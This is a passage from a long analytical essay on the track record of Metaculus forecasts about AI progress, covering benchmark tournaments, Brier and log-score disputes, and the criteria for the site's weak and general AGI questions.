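One likely reason is that a benchmark record can only improve. When a few months passed without a new paper, forecasters often put nearly all their probability close to the existing record. On the object-recognition benchmark COCO, the middle half of the forecast for June 2021 ran from 57.3 to 57.6. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record to 58.7. That gain was ordinary compared with those of the previous few years, but it fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast. When forecasting two years ahead,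 forecasters did allow for progress, but some records then didn't change. The record on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, was 87.8% in both June 2021 and February 2023, while the median forecast for the later date was 91.6%.

So part of the apparent pessimism about AI was overconfidence about the next few months. The forecasts were too narrow in general, with 22 of the 69 results landing in the top or bottom tenth of their distributions, compared with the 14 or so expected from calibrated forecasts. Prieto wrote that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The individual results don't support this, since 14 fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. Still, 14 is twice as many as calibrated forecasts would produce.

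Prieto thought the categories might show AI advancing quickly on well-defined tests while attention and real-world effects lag behind, but he gave reasons to doubt this. The supercomputer questions relied on the TOP500 list, whose machines mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI. Preprint counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, in what he called a qualitatively different time.

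Prieto was asked in the comments how much he trusted the benchmark finding, and said he was about 80% sure that Metaculus had underestimated progress so far. He did not expect this to continue automatically, because forecasters had probably learned from it, as he had.

### What the log scores mean

To measure accuracy, Prieto used a log score that compares the forecast with a uniform guess over the question's whole range:

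Score = log₂(p(x) / u(x))

Here p(x) is the forecast's probability density at the actual result, and u(x) is the density of the uniform guess. On ranges with a logarithmic scale, the guess is uniform on that scale. A score of 0 means the forecast did no better than the guess, and each extra point means it put twice as much density on the actual result. The mean over the 69 questions was 0.701, or about 1.6 times the density of the uniform guess. The mean for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times.

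About 70% of the forecasts had a positive score. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance and done worse than usual despite the prize money.

The mean depends heavily on a few questions. Two questions on graphics chips lowered it, and without them it would have been 0.93. Four questions with scores above 5 raised it, supplying half of the total. One of these four asked for the record score in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in February 2023. The median forecast was 34 times the actual record, but the forecast also concentrated some probability at the very bottom of the range, where the result landed, and this earned it one of the best scores in the tournament. The median score of 0.868 is less sensitive to extreme scores.

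Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus raised two objections in the comments on Prieto's post. He thought the 70% figure was easy to misread. Suppose someone forecasts the sum of two fair dice and gives every total exactly the right probability. A uniform guess gives each of the 11 totals a chance of 1 in 11. The perfect forecast gives more than that to totals from 5 to 9 but less to the others, so it beats the guess only two times in three. Its average log score is 0.19. A score near zero can therefore come from an excellent forecast of something hard to predict.

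Prieto accepted the example and concluded that forecasters should be compared with the best simple rule available. For the tournament, he had assumed that this was a uniform guess. That seems too generous to the forecasters on some questions, because anyone could have looked up the current ImageNet record and extended the recent trend. A forecast adds little if it can't beat this kind of extrapolation, which Prieto didn't test.

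Mühlbacher also thought the comparison with 2.17 was somewhat unfair. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. When a question stays open until shortly before the answer is known, forecasters can use much more news in their last forecast. He suggested averaging the scores over each question's lifetime, though he expected similar results. Prieto agreed that the time horizon was an important caveat.

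Within the tournament, Prieto found no link between accuracy and the time from closing to resolution, but the estimate was imprecise. The 95% interval ran from −0.002 to +0.002 per day, or about 0.7 points either way over a year. Accuracy could have dropped by as much as the tournament's mean score for each extra year without the test detecting it.

The number of forecasters made no measurable difference either. Every question had about 25 to 100, and he thought an extra person probably adds very little after the first 25 or so.

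### The earlier series with AI safety experts

Before the tournament, Metaculus had run another set of AI questions on a separate part of its site. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found 90 questions there in addition to those in the main site's AI category. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and people who worked on AI safety, and some of them met in online workshops.

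One workshop examined the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year interval before 2024 would pass without the largest experiment doubling in size, and most answered between 10% and 30%. They looked at how often the doubling had happened since 2012, broke the trend into chip prices and willingness to spend, and listed the organizations that could afford more than $20 million for one experiment. They then revised their estimates, having done more work on one question than the tournament's rules required.

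Prieto dated the series to late 2019 and early 2020 and found 34 resolved questions, 23 binary and 11 continuous. The mean log score on the continuous questions was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701. On the binary questions it was 0.246, the score a forecaster would get by always giving 59% to the outcome that happened. He found no sign of bias.

There was weak evidence that the binary forecasts were too cautious. Prieto fitted a curve to estimate how much the odds needed adjusting to match the outcomes. The best fit roughly squared the odds, which would turn a 70% forecast into about 85%. But there were only 23 questions, and the uncertainty interval was just wide enough to include no adjustment.

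The scores can't show that the experts were better forecasters than the tournament crowd, because a log score of this kind depends on the range that the question's author chose. Suppose a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 86% and 88% for the ImageNet record, and the result falls inside that range. If the question allowed answers from 80% to 100%, her density is 10 times that of a uniform guess and she scores 3.3. If it allowed answers from 0% to 100%, her density is 50 times that of a uniform guess and the same forecast scores 5.6.

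If the ranges differed in width by a factor of 2.8, relative to the forecasters' uncertainty, that would explain the whole gap between 0.701 and 2.17. A factor of 2.1 would explain the gap with the expert series. Nobody has published a comparison of the ranges, so it is hard to know how much of either gap is real. The expert average also comes from only 11 questions, so one lucky spike like the one for *Montezuma's Revenge* would add about half a point to it.

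### The questions still open in 2023

Forty-two questions remained when Prieto finished, including most of the long-range ones. No one seems to have repeated his analysis on them, and the available results are scattered across individual question pages.

On miniImageNet, a test of recognizing objects from one example, forecasters were again too optimistic. On Metaculus' question about the record in December 2024, the Community Prediction was 88.1% and the result was 86.11%. The record had apparently not moved since February 2023. AI was still improving, but researchers had probably turned to harder or more useful tests, which is a risk with any benchmark question that runs for years.

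The price spike in graphics chips passed, as Prieto had supposed. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* shows a result of 80.1 for a later date, nearly twice the figure for June 2021. The median forecasts for the two dates that remained open were 213 and 236, so forecasters still expected computing to become much cheaper.

A question's recorded result can change after it resolves. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) concerned an index that combined several benchmarks. Metaculus now gives the result for January 2022 as 121.13, but Prieto's calculations used 123.71. Using the current figure would move the result from slightly above the middle of the forecast to its lower part. This makes little difference to his averages, but it shows that a composite index can be hard to resolve even when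 every component is public.

Several more questions are due to resolve in mid-December 2026. Metaculus' last question on the ImageNet record is due on December 13 and has a median forecast of 93.7%. A question on Alphabet's market value on December 14 has a median forecast of $3.02 trillion in 2020 dollars, with the middle half of the forecast between $2.24 trillion and $4.26 trillion.

Other questions run to 2030. Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) has a median forecast of 50 exaFLOPS for the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 list of June 2030, compared with 1.1 for the fastest in November 2022. The forecast for the largest AI training run rises even faster. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* resolved at 13,500 petaFLOPS-days for January 2022 and 31,700 for February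 2023. The median for its last date is 71.9 million, more than 2,000 times the 2023 figure, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 7 million to 1.1 billion.

Forecasters had years to revise their answers to these long-range questions. The Alphabet question, for instance, opened in December 2020 and closed in February 2025. An accurate final forecast would therefore be weak evidence of how well anyone could predict the outcome in 2020. Testing that would require scoring the forecasts as they stood in early 2021, but the prize rules had given contestants little reason to take those forecasts seriously.

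Prieto's finding led Metaculus to open a question on whether its Community Prediction would keep underestimating benchmark progress. Mühlbacher announced the question in a reply to Prieto in August 2023. It used the same percentiles, so an average of 0.5 would mean no bias.

A later survey of another group gives a mixed picture. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which 413 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the combined forecast, while public attention to AI grew more slowly, a pattern that fits the explanation Prieto had considered but doubted. But even good forecasters sometimes expected too much progress on benchmarks. One of the project's staff, who finished tenth, did worst on a coding benchmark for this reason, and two colleagues made the same mistake on a test of AI research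 skills.

### The essay contest

Metaculus said it held the essay contest because a probability doesn't include the reasoning behind it. Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* notes that forecasters sometimes explained themselves in comments but had no direct incentive to do so. The contest asked for "fortified essays", which build an argument around numerical forecasts.

Metaculus accepted entries from February 8 to April 16, 2022. Each had to include at least three forecasts from a list of related questions and could not exceed 3,000 words. The prizes ranged from $2,250 for the winner to $500 for fifth place. They were named after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for arguing that AI had limits its supporters didn't see. Quality counted for two thirds of the mark and relevance to the medium- and long-term future of AI for the rest. The three judges' photographs have the file names Jack,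 Owain and Tamay. Owain is probably Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher who sat on the tournament's advisory board.

More than 20 people or teams entered. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* lists five winning essays by four authors, including two essays by Ege Erdil. The original rules allowed one entry per person, so Metaculus must have relaxed them for him.

One of Erdil's essays asks how quickly advanced AI would transform the world economy once it was in wide use. He used a hyperbolic growth model, in which the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version,

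dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is the size of the economy and a and b are positive constants. Each doubling then takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If b is 1 and the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, and the model reaches infinity after 40 years. No real economy can do that, so the model can only describe a period of acceleration before some limit stops it. With what he considered reasonable values, Erdil got about three months from wide deployment to a radical transformation. After allowing for a smoother transition, he expected general AI to arrive a year or two before the transformation. He gave a 50% chance that world output would double within a single year before it had ever doubled within four.

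His other essay is much more cautious. In it, Erdil used past shifts in the pace of economic growth to estimate when the next would come, setting aside anything known about AI. His median estimate was after about ten more doublings of the economy, which would take more than two centuries at 3% growth a year. He argued that expecting an acceleration within about 20 years would require evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6, meaning evidence six times as likely to appear if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't. Evidence of that strength would raise a probability from 14% to 50%. He found progress in AI impressive, but not strong enough evidence to meet that standard.

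The two essays are compatible, since one is about whether an acceleration is near and the other is about its speed once AI is in wide use. Erdil's cautious essay has aged worse in one respect, because he was weighing the evidence of early 2022, before ChatGPT, and AI systems have advanced so far since then that his verdict no longer settles much. A factor of 6 was never a demanding threshold. His historical starting point still holds, as does the problem that impressive AI isn't the same as faster growth. The three-month estimate remains untested because it concerns systems advanced enough to drive the economy's growth, and wide use of chatbots doesn't meet that condition.

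Marius Hobbhahn looked for contradictions between Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus users expected a gradual transition to transformative AI on questions about the economy or science broadly, but a fast one on questions directly about transformative AI. Hobbhahn concluded that the community was uncertain or perhaps inconsistent. Different people answer different questions, so it may be that no one held both views, but someone who relies on the site's forecasts gets both. This argument has held up best of the five, mainly because it doesn't depend on how AI turns out. Readers could check it in 2022, decades before some of the questions resolve, and the same method could be used to test long-range forecasts that a tournament can't score.

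In an essay, the user AABoyles asked whether AI had surprised Metaculus since 2016. Systems had mastered the strategy game StarCraft and learned to write code sooner than the community expected, and image generation was also somewhat surprising. Forecasters had anticipated the progress in protein folding and poker. Progress may have been slower than they expected on Winograd problems, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, though language models now handle these easily. The essay's verdict was mixed, as Prieto's was a year later, but Prieto used 69 questions with fixed dates, while AABoyles used a handful of famous milestones, a approach more open to bias toward memorable events.

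The remaining winner, steven0461, took the opposite side from most entrants and sketched a dozen ways in which transformative AI might fail to arrive by 2050. The most likely, at 21%, was that it would need far more computing power than people expected. The next two were that regulators and others would coordinate to prevent or delay the big investments, at 16%, and that a catastrophe would happen first, at 14%. These figures are conditional on transformative AI not arriving by 2050, so they don't measure how likely that is. No one can score them yet, but the tournament's forecasts are relevant to the first scenario. If the largest training run in 2030 is 2,000 times the size of the largest in early 2023, as forecast, AI developers will have tested much of the extra computing power in that scenario 20 years before 2050.

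## The dispute over whether the AI forecasts beat chance

The tournament supplied only some of Metaculus's AI forecasts. In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organization Rethink Priorities, tried to assess them all. He gathered 259 questions from the main site's AI category and the separate series with AI safety experts, but only 64 had resolved in a form he could use: 41 binary questions, 16 about numbers and 7 about dates. He used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, so that forecasters got no credit for answers that had already become obvious. Prieto later called the result weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

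Most of that evidence came from the binary questions. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. Dillon calculated a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer would happen if the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent. AI questions aren't independent, since one slow year can affect many of them, so he treated 2.5% as a lower bound. When he used the 25th percentile of users' forecasts instead of the median, the chance rose to 25%.

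The Brier score was 0.203, which is what calibrated forecasters would have expected from the same probabilities, but a match like this can hide a bias. When events happen less often than a crowd expects, its forecasts below 50% score better than its probabilities imply and those above 50% score worse, and the two effects can cancel.

On the numerical questions, forecasters were overconfident. Progress was faster than forecast on eight questions and slower on eight, so the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But only two of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where calibrated forecasters would expect eight. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would get two or fewer by chance about once in 500 times.

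### The questions missing from the data

Six of the seven resolved date questions had resolved early, five of them before the 25th percentile of the forecast. This pattern is mostly an artifact of looking only at resolved questions, so it is not strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI. If the median forecast for a milestone is 2040, the question can resolve by 2021 only if the milestone comes surprisingly early. Dillon therefore used all 41 date questions to estimate how many should have resolved by then. On 11 of them, forecasters had given at least a 25% chance that the event would already have happened. Their forecasts implied at least about six events, and four occurred.

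The same problem affects binary questions with a deadline. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the decade. After two years, about six questions will have resolved, all of them Yes. Someone who analyzes every resolved question will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem on 2,018 Metaculus questions collected in August 2024, of which 35 had resolved ahead of schedule. Its remedy is to leave out any question whose scheduled date is still in the future.

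That remedy doesn't help with overdue questions, which nobody has resolved although their dates have passed. The person who wrote many of the AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 of these within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. Forty is a lot compared with the 64 that Dillon analyzed, and the missing answers probably weren't a random sample. When a lab reaches a milestone, people notice and ask for the question to be resolved, whereas a No requires somebody to check that nothing happened. If the overdue questions were mostly Nos, forecasters had overestimated progress by more than Dillon found. There was at least one possible error in the other direction, an unresolved date question that commenters thought should already have resolved. Forecasters had considered the event very likely by then.

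### The claim in March 2023

The public argument began on March 24, 2023, when Vasco Grilo published *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*. He cited Metaculus's own track-record page, where the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". He wrote that the AI forecasts were "close to random predictions", since always saying 50% scores 0.25. When he recalculated the AI score from the site's data, he got 0.230.

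One of his footnotes gave a tougher comparison. About 36.5% of the category's binary questions had resolved Yes, and someone who forecast 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction. The comparison is a bit unfair to the forecasters because nobody could have known the exact share in advance, but a rough guess that most proposed developments don't happen would have done nearly as well.

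Grilo also looked for features of questions that correlated with poor accuracy. On AI questions, the crowd was less accurate when its forecast had moved more than its growing certainty could justify. This correlation, based on 33 questions, was the only one of 17 that was significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Even if it is real, the explanation may simply be, as Dillon suggested in a comment, that surprising news both makes a question hard to forecast and moves the forecast.

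Grilo had warned that other categories also contained AI questions, and he soon added them. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, reported on April 11 that the Community Prediction scored 0.210 on 64 binary questions from all the AI categories. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.160. For comparison he used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a Yes from earlier questions in the same categories:

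p = (1 + number resolved Yes) / (2 + number resolved)

This rule uses only information available when a question opens, and it scored 0.248 on AI questions. The Community Prediction therefore beat the rule on AI questions overall, though it did worse than the rule on two series of seven questions each.

### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus (2023) replied on May 30 with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, by Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred. They analyzed 64 resolved binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. They averaged the score over each question's lifetime. For all scores, lower is better.

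| | Binary questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for binary questions and a uniform distribution for continuous ones. Metaculus concluded that both aggregates "robustly outperform naïve baselines" and that the near-chance claim depended on "only a small subset" of its AI questions.

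Grilo's category wasn't a very small subset, since it had 46 resolved binary questions in April, more than two thirds as many as the reply covered. On his figures, the 18 questions outside it must have averaged about 0.15 to bring the overall score down to 0.210. Metaculus was right that the wider set is better to use, but the crowd had done poorly on most of its AI questions.

The two sides report similar scores for the Community Prediction, 0.210 and 0.207, but for the Metaculus Prediction Grilo reports 0.160 and Metaculus 0.182. The gap may arise because they used slightly different groups of categories. It may also come from a mix-up over timing, because 0.182 is exactly what Grilo reported for forecasts made a tenth of the way through the questions' lifetimes. Neither side seems to have explained the gap.

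### How well could anyone have done?

Metaculus's central argument was that 0.207 can be a good score if the questions are hard. A forecaster who knows an event's true probability, p, still has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 29% and 71%. If half of the 64 events had a true probability of 50% and the other half 20%, that forecaster's expected score would be (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.205, almost the same as the crowd's.

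The authors then simulated new outcomes many times, assuming that each question would resolve Yes with a probability equal to its average Community Prediction, which makes the crowd perfectly calibrated. This calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The authors also grouped the actual forecasts by probability and calculated a 50% confidence interval for the share of events that happened in each group. About half of the intervals included perfect calibration, as expected if the crowd was calibrated.

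So the crowd's score is compatible with perfect calibration, though a calibrated crowd would usually have done better. From this, Metaculus argued that if the data can't rule out calibration, nobody can conclude that the forecasts are near chance. That doesn't follow, because 64 questions may be too few to rule out either. Suppose a crowd says 30% on every question when the true chance is 40%. Its expected Brier score is

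0.4 × 0.7² + 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.25

which is no better than always saying 50%. Yet a test of calibration at the 5% level would detect the error only about half the time. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to move together, which the simulation ignored, and this makes such a test weaker still. Metaculus did say that it was not claiming perfect calibration.

A more direct test is whether the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 is clearly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Brier scores on single questions typically have a standard deviation of around 0.2, so the average over 64 questions has a standard error of about 0.025. The crowd's lead of 0.043 is a little under two standard errors, which is modest evidence that it probably did beat the 50% rule on binary questions. For the continuous questions, Metaculus resampled the results and found less than a 0.1% chance of doing as badly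 as the uniform guess, so luck is unlikely to explain that result. However, the uniform guess is easy to beat, as it was in the tournament.

Difficulty can't account for all of the crowd's poor score on binary questions either. The Metaculus Prediction used the same people's forecasts on the same questions and scored better, at 0.182, or 0.160 on Grilo's figures. The improvement came from better weighting and some extremizing, so the Community Prediction did not reflect everything its users knew. This matters more now that Metaculus has retired the Metaculus Prediction, because visitors to the site see only the Community Prediction.

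Even a score known to be better than chance may not be much use. Grilo pointed out that someone would score 0.210 by saying 54% for everything that happened and 46% for everything that didn't, a difference from 50% that would rarely change a decision. But a crowd that knew the answers to 11 questions and gave 50% on the other 53 would score 0.207, and those 11 answers could be very useful. The average score isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Grilo granted that forecasts on individual questions would be more informative than his 54% suggests.

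### The company as its own judge

A reader of the reply asked for the data and the analysis, noting "an obvious conflict of interest". Metaculus had good reason to want a favorable answer, since it was selling forecasting services and had received a $3 million grant the month before. Mühlbacher pointed the reader to the site's public data. He said the code was part of a larger project and "a bit of a mess", and offered to send it or publish it after cleaning it up. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published it.

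The conflict of interest is less of a concern for the headline score, because Grilo had already reported almost the same figure for the Community Prediction, although he took it from Metaculus's track-record page. For the narrower AI category, he calculated a slightly better score than Metaculus did. Outsiders have not checked the simulation or the CRPS results in the same way, and Metaculus chose which scores to put in the headline table.

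That choice affected how the continuous forecasts looked. A few confident mistakes can worsen an average log score far more than an average CRPS. On the log score, where higher is better, the Community Prediction got 0.969 on continuous AI questions and the Metaculus Prediction got 0.842. Mühlbacher explained in the comments, though not in the reply itself, that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst questions and that extremizing had made this worse.

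This agrees with Dillon's finding that only two of 16 numerical results fell in the middle half of the forecasts, and with Prieto's finding that forecasts in the tournament were too narrow. The three analyses share some questions, so they aren't independent, but all suggest that users of these forecasts should widen the ranges. There is no similar case for making the binary forecasts more cautious, because the Metaculus Prediction pushed them towards the extremes and did better.

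### AI compared with other subjects

Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than most, which would explain why AI scores remained well behind the site average. AI was not the worst category, though. In Grilo's calculations, the middle 90% of categories had average Brier scores between about 0.04 and 0.30, and AI's average was 0.230.

The gap also appears late in a question's life. Over all subjects, the Community Prediction averaged 0.160 a tenth of the way through, 0.127 over the whole lifetime and 0.092 at resolution. In the "artificial intelligence" category, the corresponding averages were 0.248, 0.234 and 0.198. The crowd's final forecasts on AI were therefore less accurate than its early forecasts on the site as a whole. Perhaps news about AI arrives suddenly, with a lab's announcement settling a question in a day, whereas an election gives forecasters months of polls. People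 forecasting on AI may also have made worse use of the news they had.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports a much better average Brier score, 0.146, for a tournament on AI that Metaculus ran from December 2018 to December 2019 with the AI Index, a project that tracks the field. The tournament drew about 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, which were written after interviews about what would be useful to policymakers. Many of the questions had not yet resolved, so the problem of missing answers applies to this score too.

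Nobody seems to have repeated the pooled calculation for AI since May 2023. Later studies give scores for general sets of questions, which are little evidence of accuracy on AI questions. *Kairosis* (2024), which proposes a new way of combining forecasts, reports 0.138 for the median forecast on 650 Metaculus questions, against 0.179 for individual forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.084 for the Metaculus community on 568 resolved binary questions and 0.100 on a subset of 414. The difference between 0.138 and 0.084 may reflect easier questions or later forecasts rather than a more skilled crowd.

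Small question sets also make comparisons between forecasters unreliable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain substantial random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. The AI record in 2023 had only 64 binary questions.

### Forecasts made years ahead

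*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), published on the same day as Grilo's first post, drew attention to the site's forecasts for general AI. A commenter, Guy Raveh, objected that these forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance", meaning that they gave no more information than a coin flip between one period and another. Grilo responded with Brier scores by horizon from the track-record page.

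| Time before resolution | All subjects: questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | AI category: questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
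| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | none | | |

A year before resolution, the Community Prediction on AI was no better than always forecasting 50%, which gives Raveh limited support. But that row has only 13 questions, and the Metaculus Prediction did well on the same 13. The rows also contain different questions, because only long-running questions can have a forecast from three years before resolution. Grilo noted that these resolve Yes less often, which makes a good score easier to get.

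In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous niplav separated these effects. Forecasts on any given Metaculus question became more accurate as its resolution approached, but it was unclear whether long-running or short questions had better forecasts. The table mixes the two comparisons, so it can't show how fast accuracy declines as the time to resolution increases.

Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* adds evidence on calibration from 798 resolved binary Metaculus questions, not all of them about AI. Forecasts for less than a year ahead were very well calibrated. Over longer periods, events happened less often than the crowd expected, as they also did on PredictionBook, where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions. The Metaculus forecasts still scored better than their probabilities implied (0.151 against 0.172 at under a year, where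 lower is better), because most were below 50% and even fewer events happened than they suggested.

Dillon thought people might be reluctant to give very low probabilities to plausible events that are years away. Impatience could have the same effect. On many questions a Yes can come at any time but a No only at the deadline, so a forecaster who wants her points soon should care more about being right if the answer is Yes. If she believes the chance is 30% and values points from a No 20% less, the log score rewards her most for answering

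0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35%

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) looks for this effect on Metaculus by comparing calibration on events with fixed dates with that on events that could happen at any time. It attributes any difference to time preference, which is reasonable only if the two sets of questions are otherwise alike.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that prices are close to calibrated in the last hour but too close to 50% when resolution is more than a month away. Correcting these long-range prices means raising the odds to the power 1.32, on average, which turns a price of 70% into about 75%. The markets overprice unlikely events and underprice likely ones. Dillon found that long-range Metaculus forecasts were too high at both ends of the scale. Applying the market correction to Metaculus could therefore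 make its higher forecasts worse.

This evidence doesn't settle Raveh's objection about general AI. The record in the reply mixes questions about AI capabilities with questions about company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus acknowledged that a good average across them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one question. Grilo's table has only one resolved question for AI forecasts made three years ahead. On that question, the Community Prediction gave the wrong answer a 54% chance, and the Metaculus Prediction gave it 8%.

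## The questions on when general AI will arrive

The forecasts that Raveh distrusted come from two Metaculus questions that opened in 2020. People usually quote them as forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means a system that can do the same range of mental work as a person. In January, Anthony (2020), presumably the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, set the easier test in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In August, Barnett (2020) set a harder test, which includes robotics, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both questions can stay open until the end of the 22nd century, and neither had resolved by the summer of 2026.

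### What would count as weak AGI

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording of the easier question. A single AI system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people in text conversations;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande;
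- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or say what it sees during the game, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four specialist programs. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system can do all this would be enough to resolve the question. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

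In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four abilities as achieved, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited the Winograd schemas to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020), the SAT to its successor GPT-4 (2023) and the Turing test to GPT-4.5 (2025), which left only the Atari game. His count is a fair summary of what AI can do, but each of the three claims applies a looser standard than the question's criteria.

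On Winogrande, OpenAI reported scores of at most 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both short of the required 90%. Current models would very probably pass, though AI companies now seldom report the test. GPT-4 easily cleared the SAT threshold, with 700 points out of 800. The difficulty with the SAT requirement is its limit on training data, which, read literally, disqualifies a model trained on eleven SAT exams, however good it is at mathematics. Developers train language models on much of the public web, where practice SATs are common, and they don't publish full lists of what they used.

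The Turing test claim rests on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which they thought was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Whether this meets the standard for the Loebner silver medal is a matter of judgment, because no program ever won the medal and the contest hasn't taken place since 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025, probably because the prize no longer existed.

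A more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 forecasters and closed with a Community Prediction of 60%. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 40% to 75%. The question was still unresolved in December 2024, and it is unclear how Metaculus eventually resolved it. The closing forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16 if the question resolved Yes and 0.36 if it resolved No. The GPT-4.5 experiment, the best evidence for a Yes, came out after forecasting had closed.

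*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for AI systems that learn by trial and error, because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. An OpenAI program found all 24 rooms in 2018, but training it took about two billion frames of play, or more than 9,000 hours at 60 frames a second. In Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the game and the "unified" rule as reasons for betting No.

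Today's general models may already be able to meet the question's *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 worked out the rules of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This result is only suggestive, because those puzzles wait for the player's next move, whereas a late jump in *Montezuma's Revenge* is fatal. AI companies also have little commercial reason to test their models on a 1980s Atari game under the question's conditions. The question may therefore stay open well after some system could meet the criteria.

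### What would count as general AI

Barnett's question also requires a single unified system, but it uses tests that "at least some humans" can pass, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on that site. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange images and audio and the judges actively try to unmask the machine. It must also solve 90% of a set of programming problems at job-interview level on the first attempt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it needs an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. A 1:8 scale model is enough, although The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the task as assembling a car.

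OpenAI's o1 model averaged more than 90% on MMLU in 2024. The minimum score for each subject is more of a problem. Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors that year in 57% of the virology questions they sampled from the exam, so even an excellent virologist could miss that minimum. The Winograd schemas are within reach of current models, and the programming problems probably are too.

The Turing test and the robot look like the main obstacles. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median forecast of May 10, 2029, from 175 forecasters, while the median for general AI was October 2033. The extra four years presumably reflect the robot and the need for one system to do everything, though different people answered the two questions.

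### How the medians moved

The table gives the median forecasts at different times, with the middle half of each forecast in parentheses where available. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder, the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question, and the rest come from stored copies of Metaculus's pages.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
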